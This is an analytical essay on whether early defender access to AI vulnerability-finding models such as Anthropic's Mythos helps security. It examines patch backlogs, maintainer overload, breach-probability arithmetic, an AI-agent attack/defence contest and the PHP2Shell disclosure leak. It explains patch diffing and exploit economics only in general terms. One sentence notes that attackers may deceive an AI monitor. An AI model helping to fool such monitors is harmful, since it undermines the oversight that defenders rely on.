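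Ordinary internet users are better protected than these dates suggest. Martin quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, as saying that about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. People whose devices update automatically will get the rest without doing anything. Whitehouse also didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which suggests an attack would require the resources of a state. But a state that found the weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

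Defenders also began this migration long before the discovery, because they were preparing for quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking cryptography. Sandberg's example of protective technology arriving first has therefore proved useful against a second threat. Replacement algorithms existed before the companies announced the weaknesses, but defenders still have to install them, which is slow.

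But migration can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Suppose a hospital finishes migrating at the end of 2030, but sent a patient's file the month before and an attacker recorded it. If the file has to stay private for ten years, the weakness would have to remain unknown to that attacker until nearly the end of 2040. Software patches don't have this problem, because an attacker who learns of a flaw after everyone has installed the patch can't go back and use it.

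## Whether defenders turn access into installed fixes

Replacing cryptography and ordinary patching are both slow. The objection to the repair premise is that defenders write and install patches so slowly that their head start will end before they finish, however good the model is.

Anthropic accepted much of this objection within weeks of starting Project Glasswing. In its May update, it wrote that progress in security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could check, report and patch them. In October, Anthropic said its partners had found many flaws, but conceded that it hadn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

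### From candidate to patch in open-source software

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of findings at each stage. A finding starts as a candidate, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms may then reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic may instead send the maintainers the unchecked finding, often because they asked for every finding.

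| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by a security firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
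| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

At least 28,365 candidate vulnerabilities, three-quarters of the total, had gone to neither a security firm nor a maintainer. The cause is a shortage of reviewers. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. By 2 November, the models had found nearly 9,000 more candidates, but the reviewers had checked only about 400 more.

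Anthropic had reported less than a third of the flaws that the firms confirmed. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic also says that it has many confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. Dividing all 5,087 reports by the 6,376 reviewed findings gives about four-fifths, which overstates the share of reviewed findings that reach a maintainer because most of the reports skipped review.

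Maintainers then have to write a patch, and by November they had done so for about one report in eight. Anthropic's May figures cover only high- and critical-severity flaws. It had reported 530, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14 per cent. The May total for all severities is a better comparison with November. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 97, or about 6 per cent, according to a June summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

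Subtracting the serious flaws from that total leaves 1,066 less serious ones, of which maintainers had fixed 22, or 2 per cent. Maintainers may have fixed the dangerous flaws first, which would be mildly encouraging. But nearly all the less serious reports had also skipped human review, so maintainers may have set them aside because they were unchecked, not because the flaws were minor.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But the backlog of flaws that maintainers knew about and hadn't patched nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had been patching about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent them nothing new, though some of the reports will turn out not to need a patch.

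Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May: most of the reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers were overloaded, and they sometimes fixed flaws without announcing it. The age of the reports no longer explains much, because every flaw reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, only 39 per cent would have been patched by November. The true share is probably lower because some patches must have gone to later reports, although duplicates among the 1,596 would raise it.

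Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This is compatible with the backlog because the average can include only flaws that maintainers have finished patching. Glasswing was six weeks old at the time, so a flaw that would take six months to patch couldn't yet have raised the average.

In the earlier illustration, makers fixed half of the flaws that defenders found, and early access closed 72 of the attackers' 300 flaws. If makers fixed 12.4 per cent instead and everything else stayed the same, early access would close 18.

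### Why one count has 629 fixes and another has 217

VulnCheck gave a much lower number in November, saying that only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings had a fix. Garrity thought this looked like "a staggering failure".

The 629 and 217 figures differ because they come from two parts of Anthropic's site. The dashboard gives totals, while the ledger lists each finding with its status. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked "fixed". In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares the two figures and interprets the 217 as the part of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger.

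The ledger's figures are consistent with his reading. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides its 7,349 entries into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The fixed and reported entries total 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087 reports, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably among the entries that the ledger still lists only as reported. VulnCheck's tracker also suggests that 217 is too low. It contains 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and a flaw usually enters the public catalogue at about the time a fix appears.

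So 629 is the better count of patches that maintainers have released, and 217 is the number of those that the ledger also labels as fixed. The labels are also a poor guide to the trend. Garrity had counted 202 fixed labels in September, and VulnCheck took the increase of only 15 in two months as a sign that repair had barely progressed. If the ledger is slow to record fixes, the increase is weak evidence of how many patches maintainers wrote in those months.

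VulnCheck also divided its count by all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody had reported to a maintainer. That is a reasonable way to judge the whole process, but it understates how often maintainers fix the flaws they know about. They fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported to them, or about 12 per cent, compared with VulnCheck's 0.6 per cent. That rate is still low, so the criticism holds, though less strongly.

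### Repairs that the public counts leave out

Neither number includes fixes that Glasswing partners made in their own products. If Microsoft used a Mythos model to find a flaw in Windows and patched it, neither the dashboard nor the ledger would change. As Cornelißen points out, outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

Partners appear to have fixed many flaws. Besides Firefox's 271 fixes, Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. But these figures don't include the share of findings that each partner fixed. A company that makes five times as many patches may have found ten times as many flaws.

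The largest figure associated with Glasswing also counts verified flaws, which may still be unfixed. It comes from Anthropic's 6 October statement announcing new access tiers. According to The Hacker News, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The figures came from a survey of only some partners, so Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

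The open-source scans therefore account for about 4 per cent of the verified flaws, so the overall repair rate depends almost entirely on the partners' 96 per cent. The overall rate would be about 68 per cent if partners fixed 70 per cent of their flaws, and about 20 per cent if they fixed 20 per cent. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by asking partners how many flaws they had fixed and publishing the total. The total would still understate the importance of the open-source backlog, because a flaw in one open-source component can affect thousands of products.

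Claude Security provides better evidence that companies can repair their own code quickly. Anthropic reported that customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source reports between May and November. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive the report from someone else. A company can assign an employee to a flaw the morning it is found. If the code runs on the company's own servers, it can also install the patch without waiting for users to update.

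The comparison isn't entirely fair. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the customers had found, so their repair rate is unknown, and companies that sign up for such a tool presumably intend to fix flaws. But the customers made their 2,100 repairs with Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, rather than with the restricted model. Defenders can evidently repair many flaws with tools that anyone can buy, provided they control the code and have staff to work on it.

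### The burden on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers lack the staff and time to fix every flaw reported to them. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. A project that can handle five reports a week but receives eight will have 30 waiting after ten weeks. If they all look equally urgent, a dangerous flaw could be anywhere in the queue, and more reports would make it harder to find.

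Cornelißen reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours in May checking the first five findings, which had arrived as "confirmed", and found only one minor flaw. By November, according to Poireault, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. The maintainers had assessed 25 reports from the published batch and found six low-severity flaws. If each report took two hours to assess, they would have spent 50 hours on those 25.

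Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers from handling these flaws in secret, but it gives up coordinated disclosure. If someone underestimates a flaw's severity and files it publicly, attackers can read about it on the same day as the maintainers.

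Curl rejected 76 per cent of the reports it assessed, while Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real. Both can be true, partly because Anthropic's figure covers only findings that an outside firm reviewed, and includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The firm checks whether the software misbehaves as Claude described, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker could gain anything from it. If a program crashes only when its owner gives it a damaged settings file, the firm may confirm the bug, but the maintainer may reasonably say that it isn't a vulnerability.

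Curl may also be unusual because people had already searched it so thoroughly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify them at once.

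Models and human reviewers disagree more generally about severity. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed on the severity of only 1,094, or 62 per cent of those checked. Cornelißen cites a later analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If a model marks nine flaws in ten as urgent, a maintainer can't use its ratings to decide what to fix first.

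Maintainers have also received reports of the same flaw more than once. Anthropic's ledger lists a finding as a duplicate if it turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump in duplicates does not support Garrity's supposition that outsiders were rediscovering the flaws. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers. The November dashboard shows 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting many that were duplicates and some that it had withdrawn. On those figures, about a third of the unchecked reports sent to maintainers were duplicates or were later withdrawn.

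### Why users install patches late

After a maintainer releases a patch, it still has to reach the software's users. The dashboard's last stage is "patched upstream", and Anthropic warns that this status doesn't mean users have widely installed the patch.

One of Mythos Preview's best-known findings shows how many steps can separate a fix from its installation. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website belongs to, say, a bank. WolfSSL's maintainers fixed the flaw, but the library is built into other companies' products. The maker of an internet router, for example, would have to add the new version to its own software, test it and release an update. The router's owner would then have to install that update, probably without knowing that the router contains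 wolfSSL. If the maker has gone out of business, the fix may never arrive.

Parts of this chain can be fast. Linux distributions took a median of one day to ship a fix, and people whose phones and browsers update automatically have to do little. More patches don't necessarily slow them down, since one update can contain many fixes.

Organisations that need their computers to run without interruption are more cautious about installing updates, with good reason. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines worldwide. A power station engineer who insists on testing an update first wants to prevent that sort of accident. Testing takes time and a spare copy of the system, and the update may then have to wait for the next planned shutdown.

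A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a careful owner might wait to install a fix. Suppose a water utility thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will attack it through a certain flaw in the next month, causing $2 million in damage. Waiting a month then costs $20,000 on average. Patching immediately requires an extra shutdown costing $15,000 and carries a 2 per cent chance of a failure costing $500,000, for an average total of $25,000. The utility does better to wait for next month's planned shutdown, when it can test the update properly. If attackers got an equally capable model and the chance of an attack rose to 3 per cent, waiting would cost $60,000 on average, and the utility would do better to patch at once.

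A successful head start for defenders keeps the chance of attack low, so system owners have less reason to patch quickly while it lasts. This is a problem for the defender-first case because owners who wait may still be unpatched when the head start ends. Nobody announces that date, and an organisation with two planned shutdowns a year can't patch at a week's notice.

Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported by *Infosecurity Magazine* in October 2026. Attackers are already using these flaws, so one would expect people to patch them sooner than most. Lohn and Jackson similarly estimate that it takes about 100 days for half of systems to receive a patch. A six-month head start that allows three months for installation, as in the earlier example, would therefore still leave many systems exposed when it ended.

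The slowest to install fixes are often trailing-edge organisations, such as small hospitals and water utilities, which have old systems and little capacity for security. A hospital may own a scanner that still works but runs on an operating system that hasn't been patched for years. Replacing the scanner could cost more than the hospital's annual computer budget. The hospital's only technician may also look after the telephones, and may be unable to alter the scanner's software without losing the supplier's support. A powerful model would do little for this hospital, because it could find 200 flaws and the technician would be unable to fix most of them.

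Anthropic similarly says that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

### Triage, translation and distribution

Supporters of early access can accept most of this and reply that developers should help with repair as well as access. Ee and Kraprayoon call for work on triage, translation and distribution, which roughly means sorting the findings, turning them into something a particular organisation can use, and getting it to the organisations that need it.

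The most suggestive evidence on triage comes from a very small project, Cornelißen's own service KIberschutz, which also uses AI to search open-source software. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers had fixed 80 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic. Cornelißen credits the service's practice of verifying every finding and attaching evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference, because KIberschutz sent eight on average and Anthropic about seven and a half. Cornelißen has an interest in making his service look good, and its projects may have had more time or easier flaws to fix. Still, the gap is large, and Arapov's remark about exploits also suggests that good evidence saves engineers time.

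However, checking each finding carefully takes time, and Anthropic's reviewers were already far behind. The company's free scanning service skips human review and sends the model's reports straight to projects that join. Each report includes a proof of concept, an explanation and sometimes a suggested patch. Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, which might prevent some of the disagreements that the curl project had. Unchecked findings have no 90-day disclosure deadline unless Anthropic later validates them, so maintainers don't have to rush to fix false alarms, but this also removes the pressure that deadlines normally provide.

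The scanner gets findings to maintainers sooner, but they still have to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service may well help OpenSSL, but it isn't meant for the overloaded projects where most of the difficulty lies. Anthropic's test of 97 findings measured the scanner's accuracy, not how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

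Funding could help the overloaded projects. In June, Anthropic was talking to third parties about reviewing and patching open-source flaws on a much larger scale. In August, it set up the Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants.

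Credits pay for the use of a model, but they don't give volunteer maintainers more time. They will speed up repair only if the organisations that receive them also write and test patches on the maintainers' behalf. The dashboard doesn't separate out the patches that the fund helped to produce, so it can't show whether this is happening. The fund's most promising aim may be to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Rewriting a component in a language such as Rust can remove hundreds of memory errors at once, including ones that nobody has found, so maintainers don't have to process a report for each. But a rewrite takes a long time, may introduce new errors, and still has to reach users.

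Automatic patching would help most if it worked reliably. Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching. For now, Claude Security suggests patches and a person has to approve each one. The Hacker News cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode which found that AI-written patches can create new risks, and adds that about 44 per cent of AI code-generation tasks introduced something risky. Because that figure covers generated code in general, it probably overstates the danger for a small, well-tested patch. Even so, a maintainer who merges a patch without understanding it may replace a known flaw with an unknown one. Automatic patch writing also doesn't help devices that can't accept patches, such as some hospital scanners.

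Trailing-edge organisations therefore need usable results and help installing fixes more than they need a model. One approach is to put the model inside products they already use. Anthropic is working with security companies on tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a result, such as an alert or a suggested patch, so a hospital's technician doesn't have to learn how to direct a model. Another approach is to send people, as Anthropic's critical infrastructure programme does through companies such as Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment. If Rockwell repairs a controller and helps its customers install the update, many utilities benefit without searching any code themselves. Johnson reports that the programme is starting with a small group of providers to learn which strategies work.

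Defenders can also reduce the harm from flaws they can't patch. In May Anthropic recommended safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs of network activity, because these help even when a patch arrives late. It also described a defensive use that involved no patch. Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

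The promote-access approach in *Asymmetry by Design* would add subsidised tools. Claude Security's 2,100 patches suggest that this would help companies with their own programmers, since a model on general sale was enough to produce them. A small water utility would gain more if the subsidy paid its supplier or a security contractor to install and maintain the patches.

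## Whether one remaining flaw defeats the purpose

Slow repair leaves attackers with many usable flaws. In the earlier illustration, early access reduced the number of flaws usable against an average installation from 300 to 228, and 120 would have remained even if makers and users had fixed everything defenders found. Critics of the worth premise doubt that such reductions do much good, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw.

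The objection that one remaining flaw defeats the purpose is strongest for a single valuable target. A spy who wants a defence ministry's plans has to copy them only once. If the ministry closes 180 ways in and leaves 120 open, the spy uses one of those, and all that repair work has failed to protect the plans. On this view, a head start is worthless unless defenders fix every flaw before it ends.

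### What a partial repair buys

Suppose each usable flaw gives attackers a 1 per cent chance of breaking into an organisation within a year, independently of the others. The organisation escapes only if none of its *m* flaws lets anyone in, so:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

| Usable flaws | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Average number of breaches in a year | Average wait for the first breach |
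|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 3.0 | 4 months |
| 228 | 90% | 2.3 | 5 months |
| 120 | 70% | 1.2 | 10 months |
| 30 | 26% | 0.3 | 40 months |

Reducing the number of flaws from 300 to 228 lowers the chance of a breach by only 5 percentage points. When an organisation has hundreds of flaws, closing one makes little difference because another would probably let the attacker in anyway. Each repair lowers the chance by about 0.05 points when 300 flaws remain and by 0.75 points when 30 remain. The early repairs therefore reduce the risk least, which is a drawback for a programme that may run out of time before it reaches the later ones.

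But the chance of at least one breach is a harsh measure, because it doesn't distinguish a hospital that criminals shut down three times in a year from one they shut down once. As defenders fix flaws, the average number of breaches falls in proportion to the number of flaws left, and the first breach tends to come later. If the aim is to reduce harm while attackers are getting better models, fewer and later breaches are worth having. Fewer breaches help less with the ministry's plans, because a second theft of the same document adds little to the harm of the first.

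The result also depends on which flaws defenders fix. Suppose 10 of the 300 flaws each give a 20 per cent chance of a breach and the other 290 each give 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one breach is 92 per cent. Fixing only the 10 dangerous flaws lowers it to 25 per cent, while fixing 180 of the others lowers it only to 90 per cent.

### When attackers must get through several layers

Most important systems have more than one barrier. To steal a hospital's records, an attacker might have to take over its public web server, get from there into the internal network, and break into the database. If each layer has 300 flaws and the layers are independent, the chance that an attacker gets through all three layers is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86 per cent. With 120 flaws in each layer it is 34 per cent, and with 30 it is less than 2 per cent.

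Cutting the flaws from 300 to 120 therefore lowers the risk by 52 points with three layers, compared with 25 points with one. Cutting them to 228 lowers it by 13 points with three layers and 5 points with one.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists "attackers only need one success" among the arguments favouring attackers and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among those favouring defenders. Both can be true, because an attacker needs only one campaign to succeed, but that campaign has to defeat every defence in its way.

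Real layers are less independent than the calculation assumes. A stolen administrator's password may open all three layers. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an attacker has such a shortcut, cutting the flaws from 300 to 120 per layer lowers the risk from 89 per cent to 48 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but further repairs could not bring the risk below 20 per cent. Some services have hardly any layers. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, which exposed private information on servers that anyone could reach.

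AI can also make the layers more likely to fail together, by making an attacker good at getting through all of them. Suppose half of attackers have a strong model and a 99 per cent chance of getting through each layer, while the rest have a 41 per cent chance. The average for one layer is 70 per cent, as before. But the average chance of getting through all three is 52 per cent, not 34, because an attacker who gets through the first layer probably has the strong model and will get through the others too. Layered defence is therefore a good response to much of the one-flaw objection, but a weaker one for the attackers that defenders most fear.

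### Detection, labour and the price of an exploit

Attackers also risk being caught. Suppose each flaw they try has a 1 per cent chance of letting them in and a 2 per cent chance of alerting defenders, who then shut them out for good. However many flaws they have, their chance of success can't exceed one in three. The risk of detection helps defenders a great deal, but it makes partial repair look even less useful. Cutting the flaws from 300 to 120 lowers the attackers' chance of success only from 33 per cent to 32 per cent, because defenders would usually have caught them before they tried the extra flaws.

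For an organisation that can watch its network well, better detection may therefore be worth more than a long list of patches. Lohn thinks AI could help small organisations, which, unlike large companies, don't have staff to investigate alerts around the clock. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve large file transfers. However, an attacker may be able to deceive an AI monitor.

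A better argument for early repair is that exploits take time to build. Repairs made during the defenders' head start can therefore lower the chance of a breach after it ends, even if they make no difference before then. Suppose an attacker has time to try only 50 flaws. The chance of a breach is then 39 per cent whether the organisation has 300 flaws or has reduced them to 120. If a new AI model later lets the attacker try every flaw, the chance rises to 95 per cent with 300 flaws but only 70 per cent with 120.

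Repairs can also make attacks too expensive for most criminals. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone, up from a top price of $3 million in 2019. iPhones evidently still had flaws that a buyer with a state's budget could afford to exploit, but a thief hoping to steal a few thousand dollars from an owner could not. Fixing most flaws can therefore protect most people even if a determined government still gets in.

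AI may make exploits cheaper. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 built exploits from published Firefox fixes for about $1,000 each. Those flaws already had fixes, so the exploits were worth much less than a secret way to attack a fully updated phone. Still, a defence that relies on skilled labour being expensive weakens when a model can do the work.

### Lohn's eighteen asymmetries

Defenders must close many holes while an attacker needs only one, but this is just one of several differences between attack and defence. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from earlier writing on cyber conflict.

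| Arguments that favour defenders | Arguments that favour attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the systems that attackers have to cross | They need only one success |
| They can limit damage, for example with backups | They choose whom to attack |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can run powerful tools on their own computers | They choose what to steal or break |
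| Attackers must get past every defence | Their targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders have to keep systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses in many places |
| Attacks are usually illegal | Many systems depend on the same few components |

Lohn lists as many advantages for attackers as for defenders, but equal counts don't make the two sides evenly matched, and he doesn't try to decide which is ahead. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others. For instance, faster attacks would give defenders less warning, while reliable patch testing would help them keep systems running.

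Early access to a model that finds flaws helps defenders design better systems and repair components that many others rely on, but it does not reduce bureaucracy or stop attackers from choosing their targets. If a programme protects 90 hospitals out of 100, a criminal who will take money from any hospital can attack one of the other ten. The 90 are better off, but the total number of attacks may fall by much less than 90 per cent.

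Lohn also imagines a strong defensive model that finds and deals with a million possible ways in, facing a weak attacking model that finds only a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker may need only one that the defender missed. Suppose defenders have dealt with 99.9 per cent of everything the weak model could find. The chance that at least one of its thousand discoveries still works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. But if the strong model finds everything the weak one can, none of those discoveries will work. The strength of the one-flaw objection therefore depends heavily on how much the two models' discoveries overlap.

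### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. The two teams in each match received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents could log in with full control, while the attacking agents knew only the opponent's network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its machine's services stopped working.

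Two teams in each of 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw significantly more often than attackers got in. But if one remaining flaw is enough to defeat the purpose, patching one flaw is not sufficient. Defending agents also often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, and sometimes broke the service they were protecting. Under either of the stricter definitions of successful defence, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant.

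Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and a challenge to claims that AI favours attackers. The sample is too small to show parity. Under the strictest definition of a successful defence, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. That definition also disadvantages defenders, because it doesn't count a team that kept the attacker out without patching anything. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, or 72 per cent, though some may have failed because they were inept.

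The contest offers some support for layered defenses. Of the 13 attackers that got in, six captured a file that proved access to a user's account, and only one gained full control of the machine. More of them would probably have got further if they had had more than 15 minutes.

Other limits make the results a weak guide to 2026. The agents all used one model from May 2025, and people sometimes had to redirect them. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software tested, and they conclude that defenders should adopt such software quickly. Most importantly for early access, both sides started at the same time. Giving the defending agents a ten-minute head start would have tested the policy much more directly.

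### How a patch helps attackers

A patch can also create danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space for 64 characters without checking the name's length. The patch adds a line that rejects longer names. An attacker who compares the old and new versions learns from that line which part of the program is faulty and that a name longer than 64 characters causes the fault. The attacker still has to find a way to send a long name to that part of the program and exploit the resulting error, but no longer has to search millions of lines for a flaw that may not exist.

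Software makers often mix security fixes with hundreds of unrelated changes, and they may release only the compiled program, which is hard for people to read. AI shortens the work by sorting through the changes, explaining what each one does, and trying possible attacks until one succeeds.

Attackers were already fast in 2025. Amazon saw groups linked to the Chinese state trying to exploit the React flaw within hours of it becoming public that December. VulnCheck found that 32 per cent of the flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2025 were under attack on or before the day of publication. In those cases attackers didn't need the patch to find the flaw, though many others would have learned of it from publication.

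Faster exploits do the most damage to organisations that used to patch in time. Under Lohn and Jackson's estimate of how quickly systems receive patches, 99 per cent of systems are still exposed after one day and 81 per cent after 30 days, so an attacker who builds an exploit in one day instead of 30 gains fairly little. If a group of careful owners patched half of their remaining exposed systems every three days, only 0.1 per cent would be exposed after 30 days, but 79 per cent would be exposed after one day. AI could therefore take away much of the protection these owners got from patching promptly.

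Defenders can sometimes hide what a patch does. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls a flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008. The patches fixed it in a way that took some skill to understand, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate, but a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days later. This kind of secrecy is harder to keep when a model can follow up a small clue. In October 2026 the chief executive of Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, said that after a researcher mentioned the upcoming disclosure of a flaw in PHP, his team used a leading AI model to find the flaw the same night.

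### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language used, by some estimates, on more than 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two related flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. The first involved PHP's limit on how much memory each request can use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. On one common type of server, an attacker without an account could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, so the website's checks could not stop it. The second flaw let one request use memory left over from another.

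According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing another issue that a human audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down. The security team, which needed a consensus, repeatedly started and stopped work.

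In 2026 the Foundation scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, but it credits later audits with showing how serious the problem was. One of these was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the programme gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. The security firm Calif began its audit on 30 July and reported a way to take over servers on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

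A PHP developer had already noticed the memory problem, so AI's main contribution was to show that attackers could exploit it. This ended two years of indecision, and the Foundation made fixing the problem its top security priority. A tool that builds exploits may be the hardest kind to fit into Bostrom's principle, but in this case the maintainers decided to write the patch because of a working exploit.

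They spent 71 days on it, and it stayed secret until two days before the planned release. By then Calif, OpenAI, Wiz, the PHP developers and several software distributors all knew about it. As Moussouris points out, each additional finder made a leak more likely.

The table combines times from Moussouris, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).

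| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| Later that day | PHP brings its release forward by a day; half an hour later, Calif posts a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 20 October, 21:57 | The first request resembling an exploit reaches OffSeq's decoy servers |
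| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard ships the fix to its own users, more than six hours early |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| Within two hours | Cloudflare sees hundreds of thousands of attempts |
| 22 October | Cloudflare's count reaches millions |

The leak seems to have come more from carelessness than malice. The forum user who broke the embargo later said they hadn't known about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard's chief executive defended shipping early by saying that attacks had begun. The Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit, and that Chainguard had let attackers study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it. Attack attempts rose from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Many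 were probably crude, but they show how quickly a published fix attracts attackers.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline without waiting for a patch. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down some supporting services until it could patch safely. Taking a website offline prevents it from being hacked but also denies users access, as some attacks would.

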